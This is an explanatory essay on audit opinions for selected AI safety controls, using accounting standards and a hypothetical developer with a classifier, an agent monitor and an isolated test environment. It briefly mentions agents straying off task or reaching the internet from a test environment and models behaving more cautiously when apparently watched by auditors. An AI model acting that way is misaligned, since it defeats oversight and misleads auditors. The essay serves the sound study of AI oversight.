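# Audit opinions on selected safety controls when the controls depend on one another

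## What does an auditor's opinion on safety controls say?

An auditor's opinion is a written conclusion, by someone independent of an organisation, on whether a claim about that organisation holds when measured against stated benchmarks. The most familiar opinions concern financial statements, but auditors also give opinions on pollution figures or compliance with a law, and they can do the same for safety controls. A control is a technical or organisational measure that an organisation uses to prevent, detect or correct a specified harm or error. Six AI companies agreed in December 2026, under a voluntary accord with the White House, to hire external auditors by the end of that month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

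Most of the vocabulary comes from two accountancy rulebooks. One is the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial results, available in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). The other is *AS 3105* from the PCAOB, the regulator of American company auditors, which covers what an auditor does when they cannot give a clean opinion on financial statements. The international standard uses "conclusion" where the American one uses "opinion"; this section uses "opinion" for both. AI auditing has no settled rulebook of its own. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026), Krywko reported that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of an AI company involves.

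### Three parties and an example

An audit of this kind needs three parties. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) describes them in its *three party relationship* as the responsible party, which runs the operations or provides the information being audited; the users, to whom those operations or that information matter; and the practitioner, here called the auditor. The auditor works to raise the users' confidence. The responsible party often hires the auditor, but a regulator, a legislature or the users can do so instead.

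Larkfield, a hypothetical AI developer, trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. It also offers AI agents, versions of the model that carry out multi-step tasks by running code and using other software. Larkfield has four safety controls.

Two of them guard against misuse by customers. Larkfield trains the model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a biological weapon. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* gives refusal as an example of what developers do when a model proves very capable in hacking or biology. Larkfield also runs a classifier, a smaller model that reads each input and output and blocks those on forbidden subjects. The classifier is meant to catch requests that the main model should have refused but did not.

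The remaining two guard against the model's own conduct. A monitor checks the actions of Larkfield's agents and halts any agent that strays outside its task, for instance if an agent assigned to fix a bug starts searching for passwords. Larkfield also keeps an isolated test environment, a group of computers cut off from the internet and the rest of the company's network, where staff try out new models before anyone knows how they will behave. This should contain the damage if a model does something destructive. The accord has similar aims. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the signatories promised internal controls that monitor models and keep them from gaining unintended access to technical systems.

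Larkfield now hires an auditor to examine only the classifier and the monitor. It plans to publish the report, so the auditor may be unable to know who will read it. In that case, the international standard allows the auditor to treat only the major stakeholders with significant interests in common as intended users. For Larkfield, these might be its business customers and insurers, although journalists, legislators and others will also read the report.

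### Criteria, scope and evidence

An auditor can judge a claim such as "the classifier works" only against criteria, or benchmarks. Larkfield's might be that the classifier blocks at least 95 per cent of a fixed test set of forbidden requests, that it screens all customer traffic, and that nobody can switch it off without a second person's approval. Under the international standard, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and users must have access to them. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. Criteria are complete if they leave out no factor that could reasonably be expected to affect the users' decisions.

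The choice of criteria can change the result. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text illustrates this with customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. If a law or a recognised expert body has set the criteria, the auditor may ordinarily presume that they are suitable. Otherwise, the company can write its own, and the auditor has to judge whether the outcome would mislead. For now, AI developers can mostly write their own criteria, which gives them a good deal of influence over what a favourable opinion means. If Larkfield had set its threshold at 60 per cent, a classifier that blocked 70 per cent would have passed.

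An audit's scope is the systems, controls and claims that the auditor examines and the period that the audit covers. Larkfield's auditor might examine the classifier and the monitor as they ran on the public product from July to December. A copy of the model that Larkfield's researchers use without the classifier would then be out of scope, even though the classifier is in scope.

Evidence is the information the auditor uses to reach the opinion. It has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, but even good evidence is usually persuasive rather than conclusive. Auditors question staff, inspect records, watch procedures and repeat some of them independently. For the classifier, that could mean sampling the logs, sending it forbidden requests, and tracing each change of its settings back to an approval. Documents alone may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician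 who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors chiefly need access to people.

### Design and operation

Auditors assess a control's design and its operation separately. The design is adequate if the control would meet its control objective when working as specified. A control objective is the result that one or more controls are meant to achieve. The operation is effective if the control worked as specified throughout the period the audit covers.

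Suppose Larkfield's monitor inspects the commands an agent types but not the web pages it opens. The monitor could run for six months without a fault and still miss an agent that leaks data through a web form, because the design doesn't cover web pages. Or suppose the monitor covers everything and sends each alarm to an engineer, but the engineer left in August and nobody has read the mailbox since. Then the design may pass, but the operation fails from August on.

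The international standard makes this distinction for a company's controls over its own reporting. An auditor who seeks the higher level of assurance must evaluate the design of the relevant controls and establish that the company has put them in place, by doing more than asking the staff responsible. The auditor must also obtain evidence that the controls operated effectively when relying on them or when no other procedure would suffice. The distinction also applies when the controls are themselves the subject of the audit. The standard's sample claim for such an audit is that a company's internal control "operated effectively in terms of XYZ criteria during the period".

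An opinion on how controls operated covers a past period. An auditor may need to state in a report on internal control that the evaluation has no bearing on future periods, because conditions change and compliance can slip. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for third-party audits of the most advanced AI developers, warns that an accurate finding may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as companies adjust models and the software around them. It recommends that each finding include explicit conditions of validity and lapse automatically when a key condition no longer holds.

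### Reasonable and limited assurance

The standards include two levels of assurance, which can involve very different amounts of work even for the same control and criteria. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and does less work, sampling fewer items, relying more on the staff's answers, and perhaps not testing controls at all.

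The wording of the conclusion shows the level of assurance. According to *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), a guide to the standard on sustainability reports from the Kenyan accountancy institute ICPAK, reasonable assurance ends in a positive form of conclusion and limited assurance in a negative one. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text gives this model wording for the positive form: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." ("Material" means, roughly, important enough to affect what a reader decides.) In the negative form, the auditor writes only that, after the work described, "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material breach of that law. This reports only what a less extensive search found, though a hurried reader could mistake it for the positive form. The auditor must therefore add that the assurance is substantially lower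 than reasonable assurance would have been.

Auditors do not ordinarily put a number on either limited or reasonable assurance. Limited assurance ranges from just above a trivial gain in confidence to just below reasonable assurance, so the auditor has to summarise the work done in some detail. Reasonable assurance does not mean certainty, because auditors test samples and rely on judgement. An auditor who does not find enough evidence for reasonable assurance cannot use that as a reason to change the engagement to a limited one.

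Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, with four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about the properties of a particular system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. They put the best of current practice at level 1, recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Higher levels on this scale also cover more of the organisation, whereas the accountants' levels don't depend on breadth, so an auditor can give reasonable assurance about something very small.

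### Four kinds of opinion

An audit has four possible results. An unqualified opinion ("unmodified" in the international text) is favourable without exception. The other three arise when the auditor finds a material failure or cannot get the necessary evidence. If the actual or possible effects are material but contained, either problem leads to a qualified opinion, which is favourable with an exception. If the effects are pervasive, meaning that they reach beyond specific aspects of the subject or affect a substantial proportion of it, a failure leads to an adverse opinion and a lack of evidence leads to a disclaimer of opinion.

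| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Example for Larkfield's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The claim holds in all material respects | "In our opinion, the classifier operated effectively, in all material respects, from July to December." |
| Qualified | A material problem exists, but a contained one | "In our opinion, except for its failure to screen image uploads in September, the classifier operated effectively." |
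| Adverse | A material failure is pervasive | "In our opinion, because it missed most forbidden requests in every month, the classifier did not operate effectively." |
| Disclaimer | Evidence is missing, and the possible effects are pervasive | "Because Larkfield kept no logs, we could not obtain sufficient evidence, and we do not express an opinion." |

The PCAOB says a qualified opinion should contain the word "except" or "exception", and rules out "subject to" as not clear or forceful enough. If the auditor qualifies the opinion because evidence is missing, the exception has to refer to the possible effects on the financial statements, not to the gap in the auditor's work. An auditor who disclaims an opinion should not list the procedures carried out, because the list may overshadow the disclaimer.

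### Disclaimers and exclusion statements

In a disclaimer of opinion, the auditor formally refuses to give an opinion on a subject the audit was meant to cover, because they could not get sufficient evidence. People also loosely use "disclaimer" for an exclusion statement, in which the auditor names subjects that were never part of the audit.

The PCAOB illustrates this distinction with a client that wants a report on its balance sheet but not on its income or cash flows. The auditor can give an unqualified opinion on the balance sheet if they have full access to the information behind it and apply every procedure that seems necessary. Such an engagement has a limited reporting objective, but no limitation of scope in the technical sense.

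Larkfield's commission has the same shape. If it withholds the classifier's logs, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion, since the client itself has imposed a serious restriction. Had the auditor seen that coming, the international standard would have required the firm to turn the work down, unless a law obliged it to accept. But if Larkfield leaves the test environment out of the commission from the start, the auditor can write a clean opinion on the two chosen controls and add: "We did not examine the model's training to refuse harmful requests or the isolated test environment, and we express no opinion on them." (A carve-out, which leaves out controls that another organisation runs, is a relative of this.)

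A reader learns equally little about the missing control from a disclaimer and from an exclusion statement. But a disclaimer is the headline of its report and a plain warning, whereas an exclusion statement sits inside a favourable report, where it is easy to miss. The international standard offers some protection. Before accepting a job that covers only part of a subject, the auditor may consider why the client wants the rest left out, and whether something more significant, with worse results, is going unreported.

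### Auditing a control and testing a model

Much of what the press calls AI auditing is model testing. NPR distinguishes evaluations of a system's capabilities, evaluations that look for problematic behaviour, and assessments of a company's safety protocols. An audit of controls falls into the third group. A capability test might show that Larkfield's model can break into a corporate network. That result would be a reason to want a good classifier, but it wouldn't show that Larkfield has one. A clean opinion on the classifier, in turn, doesn't show how dangerous the model would be if the classifier failed.

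Auditing a control and testing a model overlap. Brundage and colleagues define an audit to include both verifying a developer's safety claims and evaluating its systems and practices. An auditor who sends forbidden requests to the classifier is running a test to gather evidence for an opinion on that control. With refusal training, the two activities are nearly the same, because the control is a disposition of the model and an auditor examines it by seeing how the model behaves. A known weakness of such tests is that a model may behave better in front of an auditor than in front of a customer, which would make the control look stronger than it is. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying the identity of the supposed user. According to Krywko, the effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user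 appeared to work for an AI company.

Suppose the auditor gives Larkfield an unqualified opinion, with reasonable assurance, that the classifier and the monitor were well designed and operated effectively from July to December. The auditor also states that the audit did not cover the refusal training or the test environment. Although every sentence of the report is true, a reader could still make what Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error", which is treating one component, examined in isolation, as enough to judge the risk of a whole system and organisation. The opinion is surely worth something, or nobody would pay for it, so what may a reader conclude from it about Larkfield's safety?

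## How can an audit report cover some controls and leave others out?

Accountants have long given opinions on parts of organisations and have conventions for telling readers what they left out. The most detailed conventions are for SOC 2, an American report on the controls of companies that run systems for other companies. Larkfield is such a company, since its customers depend on a model and a classifier that they cannot inspect.

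### How a SOC 2 report is put together

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules for SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) reports. According to slides from the University of Waterloo's *Panel on SOC 2 and SOC 2+ Assurance Services* (2025), the SOC 2 report grew out of outsourcing and cloud computing. Customers wanted assurance about systems they no longer ran themselves, but suppliers were giving them reports designed for controls over financial reporting, which did not address a system's reliability more broadly.

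ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) is a typical example. ANS is a cloud-hosting company based in Manchester, and its report covers the year to 31 July 2025. Management first describes the system's services, components and boundary, along with the company's commitments to customers. ANS drew the boundary around what it calls its Managed Service Solution System. Management also picks which of five subjects the report covers: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. ANS picked only security, so a customer who worries mainly about outages learns little from the report.

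The system boundary can determine which controls an audit report covers. If Larkfield described its system as "the public model service", the isolated test environment would fall outside it, without anyone having to argue that the environment was unimportant.

A company has less freedom over the criteria, because the AICPA publishes them. Its *2018 SOC 2® Description Criteria* (2025) apply to the description, and its trust services criteria apply to the controls themselves. But ANS still decided which controls to list under those criteria and identified the risks that the controls had to address.

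Management then signs an assertion. ANS's managers claimed that the description was accurate, that the controls were suitably designed, and that the controls operated effectively, giving reasonable assurance that the company met its security commitments. The auditor tested these claims and gave an opinion on all three, which makes this a Type 2 report. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls but not their operation.

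The auditor's letter to ANS takes up three pages, and the list of controls, tests and results takes up well over a hundred. The list is worth reading because an auditor can find failures in individual tests and still give a favourable opinion. The PCAOB's auditing interpretation *AI 18*, which deals with similar reports on financial controls, tells auditors to list relevant exceptions whether or not the control objective was achieved, along with the sample size and the number and nature of the exceptions. ANS's report closes with management's responses to the exceptions found in testing. The letter makes clear that the auditor did not check those responses.

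The Waterloo panel's slides describe SOC 2 as an attestation, "not a 'certification'", although many companies advertise it as a certification. An attestation is an accountant's opinion on a claim, and a SOC 2 report is meant for a limited readership. ANS's auditor restricts its report to the company, its customers and business partners, their advisers, and regulators. These readers must also know enough to use the report, including how ANS's controls interact with other organisations' controls. SOC 3 is a similar report for general use, which a company may use as marketing material. Larkfield plans to publish its auditor's report, which would be similar to a SOC 2 report, so it would be available to readers whom the SOC 2 rules normally exclude.

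### Leaving out a supplier's controls

ANS hosts part of its service on Microsoft Azure, so the security of its system depends partly on controls that Microsoft runs. In a SOC 2 examination, the auditor can either leave a supplier's controls out (the carve-out method) or examine them as well (the inclusive method).

When a company carves out a supplier, its description must still include the services the supplier performs and the types of controls the company expects the supplier to have, according to the accounting firm Schneider Downs. These are complementary controls, which are outside the audit's scope but must work for the audited controls to meet their objective. ANS used this method for Azure. Its auditor states that the examination did not include Azure's services and that "we have not evaluated the suitability of the design or operating effectiveness" of the complementary controls.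 Readers therefore learn what types of controls ANS assumed, but not which controls Azure actually has.

The inclusive method takes more cooperation from the supplier, which has to agree to an audit, write its own description and sign its own assertion. The auditor tests controls at both organisations and gives an opinion that covers both, according to Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports*. Schellman, a firm that carries out SOC 2 audits, says this arrangement is not very common because the supplier has probably had its own audit and can hand over the report. Most of Schellman's clients choose the carve-out.

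A customer of ANS who wanted to check the carved-out part would need Azure's own report. They would have to see whether it covers the same months, whether it includes the controls that ANS assumed, and whether Azure's auditor found exceptions in them. Azure's report will probably also contain assumptions about what Azure's customers, including ANS, do. Even if both auditors did their work properly, neither has given an opinion on the two sets of controls combined.

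Customers have complementary controls too, and the inclusive method doesn't remove them. Suppose Larkfield lets a vetted biology laboratory use its model with a less strict classifier, and the laboratory identifies itself with a secret access key. If a careless employee posts the key online, a stranger can use the less strict version and avoid the strict one, even though Larkfield's classifier works as specified. The auditors of ANS and Azure exclude customers' controls in nearly the same words.

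The carve-out is optional, and AICPA's *SOC for Cybersecurity* does not use it. That report describes an examination of an organisation's whole programme for managing cybersecurity risk. Management is responsible for every control in the programme, including those that a third party performs, so the description has to address them all (AICPA, 2022). This would be a closer model than SOC 2 for an AI developer that wanted to tell the public about its safety as a whole.

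### What the "if" does to the opinion

ANS's auditor concludes that ANS's controls operated effectively, giving reasonable assurance that ANS met its commitments, "if complementary subservice organization controls and complementary user entity controls" also operated effectively. The subservice organisation is Azure, and the user entities are ANS's customers. ANS's managers put the same condition in their assertion.

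The auditor has evidence that the tested controls worked, and has judged that these and the untested complementary controls would together be enough to meet the objective. The auditor can therefore conclude that the objective was met if the untested controls also worked. A reader who wants to conclude that the objective was met needs evidence from elsewhere that the untested controls worked.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much depends on U. Suppose a reader is 95 per cent confident that ANS met its objective if the complementary controls worked, but only 60 per cent confident that they did work. ANS's management describes these controls as necessary. If that is literally true, the objective could not have been met without them, and the reader's confidence that it was met should be 0.95 × 0.60, or 57 per cent. Even if the auditor tested ANS's own controls for another year and became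 certain that they worked, the figure would rise only to 60 per cent.

The opinion also remains correct if the condition fails. If Azure had suffered a serious breach in March, ANS's auditor would not have had to withdraw the opinion, because it never covered what happens when Azure's controls don't work. This is reasonable protection for the auditor, but a reader who missed the "if" would wrongly think the opinion was unconditional.

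Even so, conditional wording is more useful than a bare exclusion statement. Larkfield's auditor wrote that the audit did not cover the refusal training or the test environment. From this, a reader can learn that these controls exist and were not examined, but not whether the classifier depends on them. Under SOC 2, management has to state the dependence, and the auditor makes it a condition of the opinion. However, management draws up the list of assumptions. The auditor checks the description against the criteria, but a dependence that neither noticed will not appear in the condition.

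Whether Larkfield's audit opinion needs conditions depends on the objective. If the objective is that the classifier blocks 95 per cent of a fixed test set, the auditor can test that directly and may need few conditions. If the objective is that customers can't get help with a biological weapon, the result also depends on other controls, and the auditor would have to add a condition such as "if the model also refuses most of the requests that the classifier misses". Larkfield can therefore get an opinion with few conditions on a narrow objective, or a heavily conditional one on an objective that matters more to the public. It may be tempted to commission the first and advertise it as the second.

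### Certificates and findings without an opinion

A management-system certificate is much shorter. A certification body, a firm that audits organisations against a published standard, checks whether a company has a working system for setting policy, assessing risks, choosing controls and correcting mistakes. ISO/IEC 27001 is the best-known such standard for information security. ISO/IEC 42001 is the equivalent for AI, and some AI companies are certified under it.

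The certificate has a scope line, often a single sentence, that defines what it covers. Larkfield's might be "development and operation of the public model service at the Dublin office". A research laboratory in another city would then be outside the certificate, even if Larkfield trains its most capable models there. Under both standards the company also keeps a statement of applicability, where it lists the controls it has chosen and justifies leaving out others from a reference list. Someone who sees only the certificate on a website doesn't see that statement, test results, or any conditional wording about suppliers, though the company may depend on its suppliers as much as ANS does.

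In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant gives no opinion. The client and the accountant agree in advance on what the accountant will do, and the accountant then reports the findings. Larkfield could ask an accountant to send 500 listed requests to the classifier and count how many it blocks, and to compare the list of people who can switch off the monitor with the current staff list. The accountant might report that the classifier blocked 481 of the 500 requests, and that two of the nine people who could switch off the monitor had left the company. The accountant would not add that the classifier was effective or that the access list was badly kept.

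This form is attractive where nobody agrees on what counts as good enough, as with much of AI safety, because an accountant can count blocked requests without deciding whether 96 per cent is acceptable. But the reader then has to decide, and may know less than the accountant. The choice of procedures also limits what the accountant can find. If nobody asks for tests of requests in Welsh, the report will contain no finding about Welsh. An accountant who had to support an overall conclusion might have had a reason to test them anyway, but this form of report doesn't include one.

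### The revision of the American standards

The AICPA is revising the standards behind both SOC 2 and agreed-upon procedures. In February 2026, it announced that its Auditing Standards Board had voted to seek comments on new drafts, partly because clients now ask accountants for assurance on subjects such as sustainability, digital assets and cybersecurity (AICPA, 2026). AICPA's *Supplementary Files to Proposed SSAE Sustainability Information* (2026) includes marked-up versions of AT-C 105 (concepts common to all attestation engagements), AT-C 205 (examinations such as SOC 2) and AT-C 210 (reviews, which are lighter engagements). A second draft would amend the standard on agreed-upon procedures, according to Deloitte's *AICPA Releases Proposal Related to Reporting Sustainability Information* (2026).

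None of this was in force by late August 2026. *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026), published by the compliance company Bright Defense, reported that the board had received 23 responses and was still discussing them. The Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing Standards Board proposes changes to attestation standards* expected adoption in 2027, and the proposed effective date is 15 June 2029. The GAO, the audit office of the United States Congress, saw no significant problem with that date if the board finishes by the end of June 2027. Bright Defense describes new provisions on assessing risk and judging evidence, including information that someone else has already reported on. These provisions could affect how an auditor uses a supplier's separate audit.

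It is less clear whether and when the trust services criteria will change. AICPA's *SOC 2 Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* still refers to the 2017 criteria, with supporting guidance from 2022. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* expects forthcoming changes to streamline the criteria and extend them to AI. Secureframe, which sells compliance software, describes a draft that would cut the number of criteria from 61 to 50 and apply to audits beginning on or after 31 December 2027. But Bright Defense reported in August that the AICPA had announced no separate rewrite. Secureframe's account may be more recent, but its figures are best treated as provisional. Until any new criteria take effect, an auditor who examines an AI developer under SOC 2 will use the 2017 criteria.

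### Leaving out a newly acquired business

Most of what ANS's auditor excluded belonged to other organisations, whereas Larkfield wants to leave out some of its own controls. American company reporting offers a closer precedent. Managers of listed companies must report each year on whether their controls over financial reporting are effective. *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) answers questions about these reports. The answers are the views of staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, and do not have the force of rules.

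The staff typically expect the report to cover every business whose accounts the company consolidates into its own. They make an exception for a business that the company has just bought, because managers may not have time to assess its controls before the report is due. The staff will not object if management leaves it out, on these conditions:

- Management must name the business and indicate how significant it is to the company's consolidated accounts.
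- The company must still disclose any material change that the acquisition makes to its own controls over financial reporting.
- The omission may last no more than one year from the date of acquisition, and may affect only one annual report.

Suppose a company whose financial year ends in December buys a rival in October 2026. It can leave the rival out of its report for 2026 but has to include it in the report for 2027. The exception also applies only to the assessment of internal control over financial reporting, as SEC staff noted in a later interpretation.

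The staff give a similar answer about certain businesses that a company must consolidate but whose controls it has neither the right nor the practical ability to assess. Management should disclose that it has not evaluated these controls and that its conclusion doesn't cover them, along with key subtotals such as the businesses' assets, revenue and net income. A reader can probably accept the omission of businesses that bring in 2 per cent of revenue, but if they bring in 40 per cent, the favourable conclusion covers much less than it appears to.

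AI safety has no ready equivalent of that subtotal. Larkfield could disclose that its agents spend 5 per cent of their running time in the isolated test environment, but that time might account for most of the danger, because the models tested there are new and nobody knows yet how they behave. Larkfield's auditor could at least adopt the duty to name the omitted control and explain its importance in words.

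Some evidence links such omissions to losses for investors. *SOX 404* (2018), a note on TheCorporateCounsel.net, describes a paper on company acquisitions by a researcher named Kravet. Kravet found significantly negative stock returns associated with acquired businesses that the buyers had left out of their control assessments. The omissions may not have caused the losses. Buyers may be more likely to leave out a business that is complicated or poorly run, and such a business could disappoint investors anyway. Even then, the omission would have been a warning sign for anyone who noticed it.

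### The rational-purpose test

An auditor can also refuse a job because the proposed scope makes no sense. Under the international standard, ISAE 3000 (Revised), the auditor must establish that an engagement has a "rational purpose" before accepting it. The IAASB, which wrote the standard, lists relevant considerations in *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*. They include what the client expects to exclude and why, who will use the report and whether it may circulate more widely, who selected the criteria, and whether the work is subject to significant limitations. The auditor may also ask whether the client means to attach the auditor's name to the subject inappropriately.

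The IAASB gives an example of the danger of a favourable selection. A company hires an auditor to report on some of its environmental programmes, all with good outcomes, while more significant programmes with worse outcomes may go unreported. The auditor may need to consider whether information about the chosen programmes would meet the needs of the report's users.

Larkfield's auditor could apply the same questions to the isolated test environment. If Larkfield built it in November and has no records for the auditor to test, the reason for leaving it out is innocent. If an internal review in August found that agents had twice reached the open internet from inside it, Larkfield may be hiding a known weakness. Larkfield wrote the criteria itself and plans to publish the report, and both are reasons for the auditor to ask more questions before accepting a narrow scope. A draft press release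 headed "Independent audit confirms Larkfield is safe" would be another reason.

If the engagement lacks a rational purpose and the client won't change it, the auditor must decline it as an assurance engagement, unless a law requires the work. Even then, the auditor may not claim to have followed the standard. Under the standard, the auditor also needs a reasonable justification for agreeing to change the terms partway through, such as by narrowing the scope, and may not disregard evidence obtained before the change. If the September tests of the monitor had gone badly and Larkfield asked in October to drop it from the audit, the auditor could not ignore those tests.

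The requirement to find a rational purpose is binding, but the questions about exclusions and favourable selections are guidance, which in the IAASB's words "does not in itself impose a requirement". Two honest auditors could answer them differently. Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *The New Rational Purpose Requirement* describes an earlier concern that clients might move to auditors who were less scrupulous about "non-representative scopes", and suggests that the revised standard arguably should have ended the practice. A client can still look for a second auditor after the first declines, and the public may never learn that the first declined. South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, thought the test needed more explanation. Its *SAAEPS 1* (2018) gives auditors of sustainability reports practical help with judging rational purpose and documenting the decision.

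Auditing standards are stricter about piecemeal opinions, in which an auditor gives favorable opinions on single items after rejecting the whole or finding it impossible to judge. The rational-purpose test applies earlier, when nobody has asked the auditor for an opinion on the whole.

### Reasons for auditing only part

There are good reasons to limit an audit's scope, and the most obvious is cost. A large cloud company may have thousands of customers that need SOC 2 reports. One audit of the cloud company can serve them all, so each customer's auditor doesn't have to repeat the same work. A related point in the Waterloo panel's slides is that customers would otherwise visit their suppliers to satisfy themselves that a system was reliable. The argument for a partial scope is strongest when someone else has audited the omitted part. It is much weaker for Larkfield's test environment, which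 no other auditor will examine.

Confidentiality is another reason to leave controls out, but it is mostly a reason to limit what the auditor publishes. ANS's customers can read about ANS's controls without learning how Azure protects its data centres. A full account of the gaps in Larkfield's classifier could help people get past it. An auditor can examine a control under a duty of confidence and report the conclusion without the details, so confidentiality alone seldom justifies leaving a control unexamined.

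A lack of expertise is a stronger reason to leave a control out. The IAASB requires the people who carry out an engagement to have the necessary competence between them. An accounting firm that can trace approvals and sample logs may have nobody who can judge whether refusal training will withstand a determined attacker. The firm can hire an expert, but it remains solely responsible for the conclusion and must know enough to accept that responsibility. There may also be no suitable criteria yet for evaluating refusal training. If suitable criteria exist for only some aspects of a subject, the IAASB allows the auditor to report on those aspects alone, but the report may then need to make clear that it doesn't cover the whole subject.

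Finally, a partial audit can start sooner. If Larkfield waited until an auditor could examine all four controls, its customers might have no independent evidence for several years. An audit of the classifier and the monitor would give them some now, and Larkfield might learn to keep the records that a wider audit will need. SEC staff accept much the same argument for leaving out a newly acquired business, but they allow the omission for only one annual report. SOC 2 and ISAE 3000 set no comparable deadline for including the test environment. Unless its customers or its auditor insist on one, Larkfield could leave the test environment out every year.

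## When do auditing standards refuse an opinion on parts?

The rational-purpose test leaves much to the auditor's judgement. Financial auditors also work under firmer rules for parts that depend on one another. Some of these rules forbid a favourable opinion on a part, while others allow one only if the auditor examines much more than that part. Standard-setters wrote the rules for financial audits, but they usually gave reasons, which may or may not apply to Larkfield's safety controls.

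### Piecemeal opinions

Suppose Larkfield sells half its services through a reseller that has lost its records. The auditor can't tell whether Larkfield's revenue is right, and disclaims an opinion on the financial statements. Larkfield's managers then ask the auditor to add a sentence confirming that the cash balance is correct. The auditor has checked the cash with the bank and found nothing wrong.

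The auditor must still refuse to give a favourable opinion on one item when disclaiming an opinion on the whole, because that would be a piecemeal opinion. The PCAOB prohibits such opinions because they "tend to overshadow or contradict" the disclaimer or adverse opinion. Contradiction is the only reason given in the international rule, which the Irish regulator, IAASA, reissued in *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026).

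The sentence about cash could overshadow the disclaimer, because Larkfield could quote it to readers in a press release and leave the disclaimer out. How it could contradict the disclaimer is less obvious, since the bank does hold the cash. But an auditor disclaims an opinion on the whole only when the missing evidence could have pervasive effects, and these may change what a correct item means. A cash balance of $80 million can be correct and still mislead readers if Larkfield owes the reseller $70 million that no surviving record shows.

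For a similar reason, an auditor who disclaims an opinion must normally leave out the section on key audit matters, the issues the auditor considers most significant in the audit. According to IAASA, discussing matters other than those behind the disclaimer may make the accounts seem more credible than they should.

The ban applies only when the auditor has rejected the financial statements as a whole or declined to give an opinion on them. The international version covers only favourable opinions in the same report and under the same accounting rules. In an example from IAASA, an auditor disclaims an opinion on a company's results and cash flows but gives a clean opinion on its financial position. This resembles a piecemeal opinion, but it is allowed because the auditor has not disclaimed an opinion on the statements as a whole.

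This can happen when a company appoints a new auditor in March, too late to watch the stock count at the start of January. The cost of the goods sold that year is the opening stock plus purchases, minus the closing stock, so the auditor can't vouch for the year's profit without a reliable opening figure. A clean opinion on the December balance sheet is still defensible, because the balance sheet depends on the closing count, which the auditor attended, and not on the opening one.

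### Opinions on a single line of the accounts

A client can also hire an auditor from the start to examine only one item. A bank that plans to lend against the money Larkfield's customers owe might want an opinion on that figure alone. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 805* (2026) is the Irish edition of the international standard for this work, and the American counterpart is AU-C 805.

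An auditor may be unable to consider an item in isolation and may also need to examine interrelated items, according to a guide to the standard, *Auditing of single financial statements and specific elements, accounts, or items* (2023). To check what customers owe, Larkfield's auditor would need to examine the sales records to see whether the sales took place, the bank statements to see which customers have since paid, and the history of bad debts to estimate how many are likely to default. Ciferi warns in another guide that this extra work surprises audit teams who expected an easier job.

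The threshold for a material error may also be lower, because the auditor is measuring errors against a smaller total. An error of $2 million might not matter in the accounts of a company with revenue of $1 billion, but it would matter a great deal in an opinion on $20 million of customer debts. So the auditor may have to examine the single item more closely than a full audit would require.

Net income and equity are the extreme cases because each is calculated from nearly everything else. Net income is all revenue minus all expenses, and equity is everything the company owns minus everything it owes. Suppose Larkfield's accounts still include $30 million of computer chips that it scrapped during the year. Its assets and profit before tax are then $30 million too high, and its net income and equity are too high by the same amount, less any effect on tax. An auditor giving an opinion on net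 income alone would have to look for errors like this throughout the accounts, which would be close to a full audit.

Larkfield's possible control objectives differ in the same way. Blocking 95 per cent of a fixed test set is like a figure for customer debts. Keeping customers from getting help with a biological weapon is more like net income, because many controls contribute to it.

### Choosing which controls to test

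Larkfield's audit most closely resembles an audit of internal control over financial reporting, because that audit also examines a set of controls. PCAOB's *AS 2201* governs these audits for listed companies in the United States. The auditor tests only some of the controls but gives an opinion on the whole set, and does not need enough evidence to support an opinion on each control. Larkfield has instead commissioned an opinion on two individual controls and none on the whole set.

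The auditor also chooses which controls to test, so a company can't limit the audit to its two best ones. The auditor works from the top down, starting with what could go wrong in the financial statements. The auditor then considers controls that affect the whole company, such as board oversight, before moving to particular accounts and the claims management makes about them. For each claim that could contain a material error, the auditor picks controls that, alone or together, address the risk well enough.

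The auditor can skip a control if other tested controls already cover the same risk, unless redundancy is itself a control objective. That exception would apply at Larkfield, where the classifier's purpose is largely to back up the refusal training. An auditor who tested the classifier therefore could not skip the refusal training as redundant.

Auditors must also consider how far one control relies on others. A program that calculates interest, for example, may depend on a table of interest rates. The PCAOB lets an auditor rely on an earlier test of such a program instead of repeating it, but only if nobody has changed the program since, the controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective, and the auditor keeps testing those controls. Larkfield's classifier is also an automated control, so a test of it in July is weak evidence about December if anyone could have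 changed its settings in between.

### Two small weaknesses

An auditor who finds a weakness in a control has to judge how serious it is. In these audits, a material weakness is "a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies" that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error will get past the controls. A single material weakness requires an adverse opinion on the company's internal control. The auditor can't write that the controls were effective "except for" the weakness.

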